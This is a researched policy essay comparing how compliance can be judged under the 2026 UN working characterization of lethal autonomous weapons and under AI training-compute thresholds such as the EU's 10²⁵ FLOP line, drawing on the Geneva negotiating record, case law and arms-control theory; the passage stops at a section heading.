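# Judging compliance by a definition of autonomous weapons or by a compute threshold

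## What it takes to judge whether a rule has been kept

A law that restricts a technology must specify what it covers. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent more than a decade trying to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. For the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the European Union, among others, has written into law a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train the model. An inspector, court or rival government checking whether someone has kept the rule faces a different task in each case.

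### The weapons talks and the operation count

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1981 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, so states can add a weapon without reopening the whole treaty. The CCW's 128 states parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The legal news service Jurist reported that in November 2026, opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, kept the parties from opening negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them.

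The parties took up the subject in 2013, when they agreed to hold informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* recounts that talks began in 2014 and that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. The word "experts" is slightly misleading, since the group is open to every party and its members speak for governments. States outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups can observe. The GGE cannot make law. Its task, according to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In September 2026 it agreed on a final report, which contains a working description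 of the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". The GGE now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

An autonomous weapon, in ordinary terms, is one that selects its own target. After someone launches it or switches it on, its sensors and software search for something that fits a target profile, and the weapon attacks what they find. UN guidance, as cited by Jurist, describes systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to fire does not fit that description, even if the drone flew itself to the target area.

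Training compute needs a little arithmetic. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts over and over as it works through training data. One step of that work, such as multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making the model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). The two relate as distance does to speed. Their example is the Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, running for a week:

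312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same rate, reaching it would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year.

### Classification, measurement, verification

People who call a rule "checkable" may mean any of three things. *Classification* is deciding whether a case falls under the rule when all the facts are known. *Measurement* is establishing the value or fact that the classification depends on. *Verification* is having someone other than the party being judged confirm that value or fact. A rule can make one of these easy without making the others any easier.

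British road traffic law regulates driving with both a verbal standard and a numerical limit. Under *Meaning of careless, or inconsiderate, driving*, a section of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives without due care if the driving "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". Magistrates with a perfect film of the journey, showing the distance to the car in front and the state of the road at every moment, could still disagree about whether a careful driver would have overtaken there. A speed limit removes that disagreement because they need only compare two numbers, such as a speed of 58 mph and a limit of 30 mph.

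People can agree on a numerical limit and still dispute how compliance with it was measured. The High Court's *Connell v Crown Prosecution Service* (2011) concerned a motorcyclist on a road where everyone agreed the limit was 70 miles an hour. A police officer judged by eye that he was doing more than 90, then followed him and got a similar figure from a timing device in the police car. The device mattered because, under the statutory section *Speeding offences generally*, a driver cannot be convicted solely on one witness's opinion of the speed. The Secretary of State had not approved that type of device, and Connell argued that the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988* therefore required the court to ignore the reading. He lost because the judge held that the approval requirement applies when the prosecution proves the speed by producing a record or a certificate, and here the officer had given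 evidence in person. The judgment also recounts an earlier case, under an older version of the same section, in which a radar gun had measured a driver at 58 in a 30 zone. He won his appeal because the prosecution had not proved that the gun was of an approved type.

Enforcing a speed limit requires type-approved devices and signed certificates, and the accused gets seven days' notice of the documents and can require whoever signed them to come to court. The police also measure the speed themselves, so measurement and verification largely coincide. Training compute, by contrast, is reported by the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the arrangements of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported figures and that none had an independent technical means of confirming them.

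A rule that sets a number still requires some classification. The speeding offence covers "a motor vehicle on a road", and courts can have trouble deciding what counts as a motor vehicle or a road. Applying a compute threshold likewise requires deciding what counts as "training" and as a "model".

### Rules, standards and lines that both sides can see

Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the duty of due care a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content in advance, while a standard gets its content after somebody has acted. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone must work out beforehand where the line should go. A standard tends to cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. People are more likely to follow a rule when they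 can cheaply find out what it requires.

A rule is written once and applied many times, so it is most useful when the same question keeps coming up, as with a motorway speed limit. This reasoning applies less well to the most advanced AI models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) counted only a few companies capable of the largest training runs, and those only once or twice a year. With so few cases, a compute threshold cannot save much adjudication. It is probably most useful as advance notice, especially to the many developers far below it, who can tell without a lawyer that the extra duties don't apply to them.

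A simple rule gets some cases wrong. A speed limit of 30 catches a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road at dawn, but not a reckless one doing 28 past a school. Kaplow treats this problem separately from the question of timing, because it comes from a law's simplicity, and rules can also be complicated. A speed limit that varied with rain, light and traffic would make fewer mistakes but would be very hard to obey. A single figure for training compute is about as simple as a rule gets. Heim and Koessler, who favour such figures, concede that some models above the threshold may pose little danger and some below it a great deal.

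Between governments there is often no court to apply either kind of law, so a line has to hold because each side expects the other to respect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asked how adversaries who can barely communicate manage to observe limits. Both must settle on the same limit, and each must be confident that the other has done so, which favours limits that stand out. In an informal trial, Schelling had people divide $100 with a partner they could not talk to, and neither got anything if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. When players had to choose the line on a map where two opposing forces would stop, without seeing the other side's choice, most on both sides chose the river.

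Schelling's real-life example is poison gas in the Second World War. "No gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances. Allowing gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, might also have been sensible, but neither side could have counted on the other to arrive at the same limit. Schelling concluded that the terms of a tacit agreement must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. A negotiator who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can hold firm there, but after a retreat to 49 the other side will expect more. The limit on gas depended on deterrence as well as clarity. In a passage from another book, *Arms and Influence*, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling calls any understanding about gas voluntary and reciprocal,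 and enforceable only by the threat of using gas in return.

A compute threshold looks weak by this test, since 10²⁵ operations differ from 9 × 10²⁴ only in degree. But Schelling also noticed that parties bargaining openly are strongly drawn to round numbers, and a power of ten is a very round number. "No weapon that selects its own target" sounds far more like "no gas". But soldiers know when gas has reached them, whereas a drone that chose its own target can leave the same crater as one whose pilot chose it. A line that everyone recognises is of limited use if neither side can see whether the other has crossed it, and both the weapons definition and the compute threshold have this problem.

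### Triggers and bans

How hard people will dispute a threshold depends on what happens to those who cross it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements and separates "strict" thresholds (bans), above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" thresholds (triggers), above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Two of the proposals use both, with licensing from 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibition from 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the EU's AI Act begins to require notification, risk assessment and incident reports.

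A developer who would openly cross a trigger and accept the duties that follow has more to gain from understating that figure under a ban. Suppose that a model above the line is worth V more to the developer than the best model it could make below the line, and that the duties cost C. Understating the count saves the developer C under a trigger and gains it V under a ban. The developer would accept the duties only if V were greater than C, so the ban offers the larger reward for cheating. The gap is wide if tests and paperwork cost little compared with what the model earns. Between states, V may include a military advantage.

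A developer unsure whether a training run has reached a notification trigger can notify the regulator anyway and lose little. Under a ban, being cautious means giving up the model, so it becomes worth paying people to argue about what the ban covers. Errors in the number also do less harm under a trigger, because the regulator can look more closely after being notified. For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an initial filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise says that, if governments use thresholds at all, they may work best as a cheap first screen.

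In the CCW, states have discussed banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing international law and regulating the rest. Both the ban and the regulations would apply only to weapons that meet the definition, so a state that fears losing a weapon to the ban has a strong reason to want a definition narrow enough to exclude that weapon.

### Whether a number makes compliance checkable

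Supporters of a compute threshold can argue that the alternatives are harder to check. A regulator could instead write a rule about a model's capabilities or risks, but Heim and Koessler judge both to be much harder to measure than compute. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts and calculate it cheaply before release, and a company that rents out the chips can confirm the amount without learning the developer's secrets. A developer who uses less compute to escape the rule will generally end up with a weaker model. Ansari argues that large runs need buildings, advanced chips and a great deal of power, which outsiders can detect, and that governments can restrict access to the chips. The count doesn't have to be exact either. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so an error by a factor of two amounted to six months' growth.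 Records and arithmetic can narrow a dispute about how much compute was used, but they can't settle what a competent and careful driver would have done, or how much human control over a weapon is enough.

The opposing view is that a numerical threshold only moves the ambiguity to where fewer people can see it. Heim and Koessler themselves acknowledged in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, and they would exclude the later fine-tuning that the EU's text suggests including. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays four techniques by which a developer can match the capabilities of the most advanced models while staying below the threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation at inference, when the finished model produces its answers. None of the regimes it surveys attaches a duty to inference computation. On this view, the meaning of the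 rule is still disputed, but now by engineers and lawyers inside the company that benefits from a low figure, as they decide which operations to count and which runs to add together. Delegations in Geneva can hear one another dispute the words "human intervention", whereas anyone disputing a FLOP count needs the developer's logs and has to know which ones to request.

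## How governments argued over the definition of an autonomous weapon

Delegations in Geneva began discussing autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of experts in 2014. In November 2026 they still disagreed about what such a weapon is and whether it needs any new law. The two disputes are hard to separate because the governments that saw the least need for new rules also tended to want the narrower definition.

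International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose harm to them would be excessive for the military gain. Russia considers this enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and saw "big advantages" in the weapons, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while most governments at the November conference held that international humanitarian law was not designed for automated targeting.

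Governments also disagreed about the role of humans. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account of an earlier session by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that both countries objected to references to human control as a critical issue for the talks. By 2026 Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. Cuba wanted the definition to include "meaningful human control", covering everything from a weapon's design to the attack.

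The experts who met in 2020 and 2021 could not agree on a report (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, 2021), but support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025 a group of 42 states said it was ready to negotiate from the chair's draft. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

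### Four definitions

Governments came to these talks with definitions they had written for their own purposes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, brought the shortest definition, which appears in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

| Source | What makes a weapon autonomous | Existing weapons it leaves out |
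|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Homing missiles fired at a target that an operator has selected. The directive as a whole also does not apply to mines |
| China, position paper (2018) | It is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | Practically everything in service |
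| United Kingdom, military doctrine (2017) | It understands a commander's broader intent and works out its own course of action | Everything in service at the time |
| ICRC | It selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Remotely piloted drones, and missiles aimed at a target that a person has chosen |

Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the US military, requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. Because it does not ban these weapons, it can define them fairly widely. The Phalanx, a gun that ships use against incoming missiles, counts as autonomous when it picks its own targets, even though a sailor watches and can stop it. The directive classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" selected by an operator. The US government ordered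 a revision in June 2026, and the wording compared here is from the 2023 edition.

Under the definition in China's paper, a weapon must have all five characteristics to count. A weapon with a working off switch therefore falls outside the definition, however freely it chooses its targets, and so does one that kills selectively. Armies have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of circumstances, so a ban on such weapons would restrict them very little. In April 2018 China said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons.

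British doctrine counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had something like comprehension, which allowed the government to say that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. A House of Lords committee later asked for a definition that the armed forces could use, but the government declined to adopt one.

The ICRC's definition is much broader. Read literally, it even covers a landmine, whose sensor determines when and on whom it goes off. The ICRC wants to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so its definition only has to identify the weapons the rules will address. Norway took the same view in Geneva. It argued that the definition could safely include ship-defence guns because they raise no particular concern about human control and the rules could treat them accordingly. That argument offers little reassurance to a government that expects the definition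 to set the scope of a ban.

### From the December draft to paragraph 25

From 2024 the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on a "rolling text" that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The group called its description of the weapons a "characterization" to avoid committing anyone to a legal definition. The last year of drafting began from the wording in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The consensus on that wording was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was settled until everything was.

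The final session opened on 31 August 2026. In den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours, and they spent the whole first day on the characterization, by then paragraph 25 of the draft report. He put a compromise on the screen that afternoon. On 4 September the group adopted a different version, which Aurel Sari reproduces and criticises in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

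| Element | 18 December 2025 | Chair's compromise, 31 August 2026 | Adopted, 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | components "that operate together" | components "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "to identify, select and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
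| Death | Absent from the main sentence | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Absent human | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human being operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

All three versions require a weapon to identify, select and engage targets. The American and ICRC definitions mention only selecting a target and attacking it. Each added function can exclude more weapons, because a weapon must perform all of them to meet the definition. Norway had wanted identification to be just one possible sign of an autonomous weapon, and it called its acceptance of the longer list a big concession.

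South Africa proposed adding the word "positively" so that the definition would cover systems that can "positively identify" a target, for the sake of certainty and accountability. Norway agreed that a weapon ought to be able to do this. But if the definition required it, the rules would not cover the weapons people should worry about most, those too crude to identify their targets reliably.

### Which parts belong to the weapon

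An autonomous weapon can be spread across several units. A radar may find the target, software in a command post may choose it, and a drone may strike it. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session on 31 August, Russia wanted the definition to cover systems divided in this way. Mexico defended "functionally integrated" for the same reason. Israel feared that the phrase would also cover outside sources of information that a weapon merely relies on, and proposed "integral" components. The United States thought it was the functions that had to be integrated, and proposed a clause saying so.

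In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he thought meant the same thing and would be easier to translate. Most delegations could accept it, though the United Arab Emirates found the old phrase technically more precise.

Sari doubts that the meaning stayed the same, and if he is right, the compromise made Israel's problem worse. He reads functional integration as limiting the system to parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under that wording the station would not be part of the weapon. "Operating together" suggests a looser connection. In a network of sensors and software, the parts that contribute to an attack may change from one attack to the next, and it may be impossible to list them in advance. Sari adds that states might then have to include assets that are not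 weapons in the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war.

### What it can do or what it was built to do

India and Israel wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that weapons are normally defined by their design because design reflects intended use, which lawyers examine when they review a weapon. China went further, proposing to limit the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device for lighting up or marking a battlefield, which might kill someone in extreme circumstances but isn't built to do so.

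Norway replied that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove". Designers build most weapons to produce some physical effect, which soldiers then use for various purposes, so a test of intent to kill people would cover only anti-personnel weapons. Switzerland objected that the test would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. In den Bosch gave the example of the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. India itself pointed out that the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers weapons "primarily designed" to burn, has led to disputes, but it thought that "designed to" alone would avoid them.

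The chair's compromise dropped "can", perhaps by accident. India welcomed the result as a middle way between the two camps. But Britain, Ireland, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all asked for the word back, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon, and it returned as "capable of". On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered tests based on design or primary function and had not adopted them, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

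This was probably the most useful result of the week for anyone judging compliance. Evidence of a designer's purpose is in documents that the suspected state controls and can write with the definition in mind, whereas other states can, at least in principle, observe a capability in a test or on a battlefield.

### Whether the weapon must kill

The name of the talks has included the word "lethal" from the beginning, but governments had not agreed on what it adds to the definition. Russia wanted the definition to require that an attack cause death. Otherwise, it would also cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, which Russia considered outside the group's mandate. The United States, India, Israel and South Korea supported including the phrase "with lethal force". Austria, Panama and others pointed out that international humanitarian law has no category based on lethality. It protects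 civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Panama's delegate asked whether the definition would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's leg.

Norway objected that if a weapon counts as lethal only when somebody dies, nobody can classify it until after it has been fired. Pakistan made the same point and said it could consider "lethal force" only as a description of what a system can do. Ukraine questioned the need for the debate, arguing that international humanitarian law does not define "violence" or "collateral damage" and that people can apply common sense.

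Switzerland suggested "force", Brazil "physical force" and Russia "lethal consequences". The adopted phrase, about loss of life, looks closest to Russia's. On its own it would bring back Norway's problem, but two things prevent that. First, In den Bosch recorded that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of attack, so the weapon must be able to kill but need not have killed anyone. Second, the group kept a subparagraph from the December draft under which a system still meets the definition when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects.

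If a weapon counts as lethal whenever it is capable of killing, the lethality requirement excludes very little, since a weapon that can destroy a vehicle can usually kill the people inside. Switzerland asked the requirement's supporters what exactly they wanted to exclude. The clearest answer was China's example of an illumination device, but this test might not exclude even that, because China's complaint was that such a device can kill.

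### One target, a group or a category

The most consequential argument was over how much a human must decide before a weapon no longer counts as autonomous. Under the December draft, a weapon could still count as autonomous if a human had set the "parameters" of its target. By June the chair had added an exclusion for cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". Brazil understood the exclusion as a way to leave out fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades. Norway accepted it reluctantly and called the new text a marked step back.

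A soldier who picks out one tank on a screen has chosen the target, while one who tells a weapon to attack anything that looks like a tank has only described it. Groups are harder to classify, because a group could be five tanks that a soldier has seen parked by a bridge or, loosely, all the tanks in a valley. Pakistan warned that armies generally pick out groups by their characteristics. If "tanks in that valley" qualified, the exclusion would leave little for the rule to cover. It would exempt even the kind of weapon that had prompted the talks, which is sent over a wide area for a long time to select its own targets within a category.

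In den Bosch, the chair, proposed adding "specific" before "group of targets". The ICRC, with Austria, Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and several others, wanted "group of specific targets", so that a human must have chosen each target in the group. Russia refused, arguing that the group as a whole could then become the target, with no requirement to acquire each element of it. The chair thought the change would make the word "group" pointless. Mexico and Pakistan suggested avoiding the problem with "specific target or targets". China wanted to delete the sentence under which a weapon stays within the definition even if a human has described its potential targets, because the sentence might cover ordinary missiles.

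Brazil also raised the problem that circumstances can change after an operator chooses a target. A loitering munition circles over an area before diving on its target. An operator may give it one specific target and then leave it to search for hours or days, while civilians arrive or the target moves next to a school. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also determined the "time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates.

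The chair proposed "the moment of engagement", which drew immediate objections. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching a missile or a torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will hit. Turkey noted that a weapon would now have to pass two tests instead of one to fall outside the definition, so the definition would cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems. Britain preferred "circumstances", but India asked what determining the circumstances of an engagement would mean. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

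The phrase "specific group of targets" stayed in the text, and In den Bosch read an explanation of it into the record on 4 September. Under that explanation, the phrase means a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category within which the system chooses what to attack. This gives Pakistan and the ICRC much of what they wanted, but in a chair's statement rather than in the phrase itself. The statement covers how people choose targets but not timing.

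### Ireland's objection to watertight wording

Partway through that first day, Ireland's delegate argued that trying to agree on an exact, watertight characterization before negotiations was futile, and that such language might not exist. Pakistan had already argued that no instrument under the CCW began with a perfect description of its subject, because states refine descriptions through negotiation and practice. Switzerland also wanted to leave the final scope to the negotiations.

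This view has merit, because delegations could not know how much a phrase would restrict them until they knew what duties would follow from it, so they had to argue over each phrase as if it might bring the strictest duties. The states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 settled their definition during the negotiations. But Norway argued that even provisional limits are hard to move once they are in the text, and that it is easier to narrow a broad definition later than to widen a narrow one. Ireland apparently shared this concern, since in the same speech it criticized both the exclusion for chosen targets and the phrase "designed to" as loopholes.

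Ireland's argument concerns the order of work. It does not help whoever must eventually apply a binding rule, because that person will have to decide whether the rule covers a particular weapon and resolve any ambiguity that diplomats found useful.

### What disappeared in the last week

While delegations argued about which weapons the text covered, they also reduced what it would require. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. On 3 September, In den Bosch introduced a revised report and announced that he had removed the former paragraph 34, which Austria described as covering manufacturing and other issues. According to the United Nations transcript, he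 removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

This loss affects verification because no other paragraph in the December draft prohibited states from building or holding such weapons, and the neighbouring prohibitions concerned their use. Inspectors could in principle look for factories and stocks in peacetime. If only use were banned, they would have to wait for an attack and then reconstruct how the weapon had chosen its target.

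The chair also softened other passages. He adjusted several to reflect states' differing legal obligations and trimmed one so that it no longer interfered in what he called internal matters. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep a paragraph on the human role. The adopted report still requires "control and human judgment", but it omits the December draft's qualifier "context-appropriate". Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the phrase as creating any standard beyond existing law or requiring constant direct control.

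The following week, Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Switzerland had called even the 3 September draft the minimum basis for going further. Presenting the finished report, which all the parties had accepted, In den Bosch called it "a monumental result".

### The November conference

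The Review Conference, at which the parties decide what happens next under the convention, opened on Monday 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the start in a dispute over observers' rights. Russia had signalled this in August, when it accepted the GGE's rules on observers for that session only, and on condition that campaign groups did not accuse states of anything.

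The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced its decline almost hour by hour. Løvold criticizes the outcome and bases parts of the account on what delegates said informally. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions.

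At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It already left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

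The word "elaborate" was already in the mandate that states gave the GGE in December 2021, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). But the group must now produce an instrument, whereas earlier mandates asked for measures or elements. It has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward", Jurist reported, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

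### Whether the definition blocked the treaty

The lack of a definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a treaty mandate. Agreement on paragraph 25 came ten weeks before the conference and did not visibly make a mandate easier to get. In Løvold's account of the final days, the disputed phrases concerned what states would do and how far they would be bound. Nobody is reported to have refused because the definition was too wide or too vague.

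Russia and Turkey had objections that no improvement in the wording would have met. Russia joined the consensus on paragraph 25 and a week later repeated that it saw no need for new rules. Turkey accepted the report in a speech on 4 September, but added that the group's work should not serve even as a step towards a binding instrument.

Because decisions required consensus, a minority's objection then determined the outcome. Article 36, a British campaign group, had already judged in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, written after the joint statement of September 2025, that it was close to likely that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. That forecast did not depend on how the definition turned out.

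The case for blaming the definition is that the September agreement committed states to little. Paragraph 25 is expressly without prejudice to any later understanding and leaves room to include or exclude types of weapon. Pakistan stressed that it does not prohibit or permit anything by itself. In den Bosch asked delegations only whether they could live with the text, and Norway was content to leave the relationship between two sentences in it as "constructive ambiguity". Sari's post on EJIL: Talk! was headlined with the question of whether this was consensus without agreement, and he expects the unresolved questions to return in any negotiations. A state can accept a loose description of a weapon while it is free to keep that weapon, but it may read the same words very differently once they determine what it has to give up.

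States have not yet tried to agree on a definition when the definition would have consequences for them, so the September agreement does not show that they have solved the problem. The lack of a settled definition is no reason to refuse to negotiate, since states would settle one by negotiating. The mandate was blocked in November because a few governments were unwilling to commit to binding rules and the procedure gave each of them a veto.

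Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. No state would then have a veto, and the willing majority could adopt the broad definition that many of them wanted. The governments that fought hardest for a narrower definition could, however, decline to join.

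## Applying the 2026 wording to actual weapons

An official who has to decide whether a particular weapon is a LAWS can start from paragraph 25 and its subparagraphs. In den Bosch's understandings of 4 September 2026 are not part of the text, but they fill some of its gaps. Together they give five questions, in this order:

1. What is the system? The assessor lists the weapon or weapons and whatever operates together with them, such as radars, software and launchers.
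2. Can this combination identify, select and engage a target? It must be able to do all three.
3. Can it do so in a way that kills? It counts if it could kill, even if a given attack only injures someone or wrecks a vehicle.
4. Can it do all this without intervention by a human being who is operating it?
5. Did the people who planned, decided on or carried out the attack determine the specific target, or a specific group of targets? If they did, the characterization does not cover the system. If they only described a category, it does.

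What the designers had in mind is irrelevant throughout, and so is the system's main function.

All but the last item on the list concern what a system can do, which is the same whether it is in storage or in use. The last item, who determined the target, depends on the particular attack. A weapon that can hunt for tanks unaided might therefore fall outside the characterization when its operator assigns it a particular tank, but inside it otherwise. Or it might always fall inside, because it always has the capability. The chair's statement supports both readings, since it stresses what a system can do but keeps an exclusion that depends on how people prepared an attack. Only the reading based on capability would work for a ban on making or holding weapons, because nobody has planned an attack at that stage.

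The word "identify" has no agreed meaning either. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found five uses of it in the Geneva talks. It can mean detecting that something is there, confirming that an object is the one the operator intended, or matching an object to a stored profile. Some delegations used it for people drawing up the profile beforehand, and others for the legal judgement that an object is a lawful target. Almost anything with a seeker can identify a target if that only means detecting it, but hardly any existing weapon can if it means making a legal judgement. In September 2025 the group discussed a definition based on matching to a profile, but the December draft left it out. Sari considers matching the dominant sense, and the cases below assume it.

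| Case | Can it find and attack a target unaided? | Who determined the target? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Yes | The crew set criteria and the gun applied them | Covered |
| Missile fired at one chosen tank | It homes in, but normally does not choose | The operator | Not covered |
| Loitering munition sent to find any radar of a given type | Yes | Planners chose the type, the munition chose the radar | Covered |
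| Drone homing on a target its operator marked | It completes the attack unaided | The operator | Not covered |
| Network of changing sensors and launchers | It depends on which parts are connected and whether someone must approve | It varies from strike to strike | No single answer |

### The ship's gun and the missile

The Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. A sailor can stop it, but it still meets the criterion of being able to act without intervention.

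Two assessors could still disagree about "select". According to Sari, Britain argued in 2018 that the Phalanx detects targets by parameters a controller has specified, and cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. This position is harder to defend under the 2026 wording, because subparagraph (a) keeps a system within the characterization even when people have set the characteristics of its targets.

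The requirement that the system be able to kill is harder to apply. The gun usually shoots at missiles, which have nobody on board. The gun could presumably also bring down an aircraft with a crew, and its main function is irrelevant. But suppose that in automatic mode the software lets the gun fire only at objects moving as fast as a missile. An assessor who considers the gun and its ammunition will conclude that it can kill, while one who considers the system as the crew has configured it will conclude that it cannot, except by accident. Paragraph 25 does not specify whether a capability includes what a machine could do with different settings.

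The missile fired at one tank looks easy by comparison. Sari thinks such a missile uses its seeker to refine the point of impact and does not choose between possible targets. Even an assessor who thought the seeker could choose would have to accept that the operator had already determined the target.

Some missiles, however, lock on to a target only after launch. The operator fires expecting the seeker to find the right tank. That is a safe assumption when only one tank is in view, but if there are six, the seeker determines which one is hit. Sari adds that if the operator widens the release parameters so that the missile may hit any tank within a search area, it begins to resemble a weapon that selects its own targets. Paragraph 25 does not specify how wide the area must be for the missile to count as such a weapon, so two assessors could draw the line at different widths.

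The same difficulty arises with groups. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, described munitions that work in two stages. The operators choose a concentration of targets, then a carrier flies there and releases smaller munitions, each of which selects its own target. The US Army designed one of its missiles to carry six such submunitions up to 190 miles, and each could search for and attack armoured vehicles. The chair's explanation appears to exclude this weapon, since the operators have identified a particular formation. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, Bangladesh had objected to the phrase "specific group of targets" because it could allow a system to identify individual targets within a broader category.

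If the formation drives off while the weapon travels the 190 miles and another column takes its place, the submunitions will attack whatever armour they find. One assessor would say that people determined the group and the weapon hit the wrong one. Another would say that people had in effect ordered an attack on a category, namely any armoured vehicle at that spot.

### The radar hunter and the marked target

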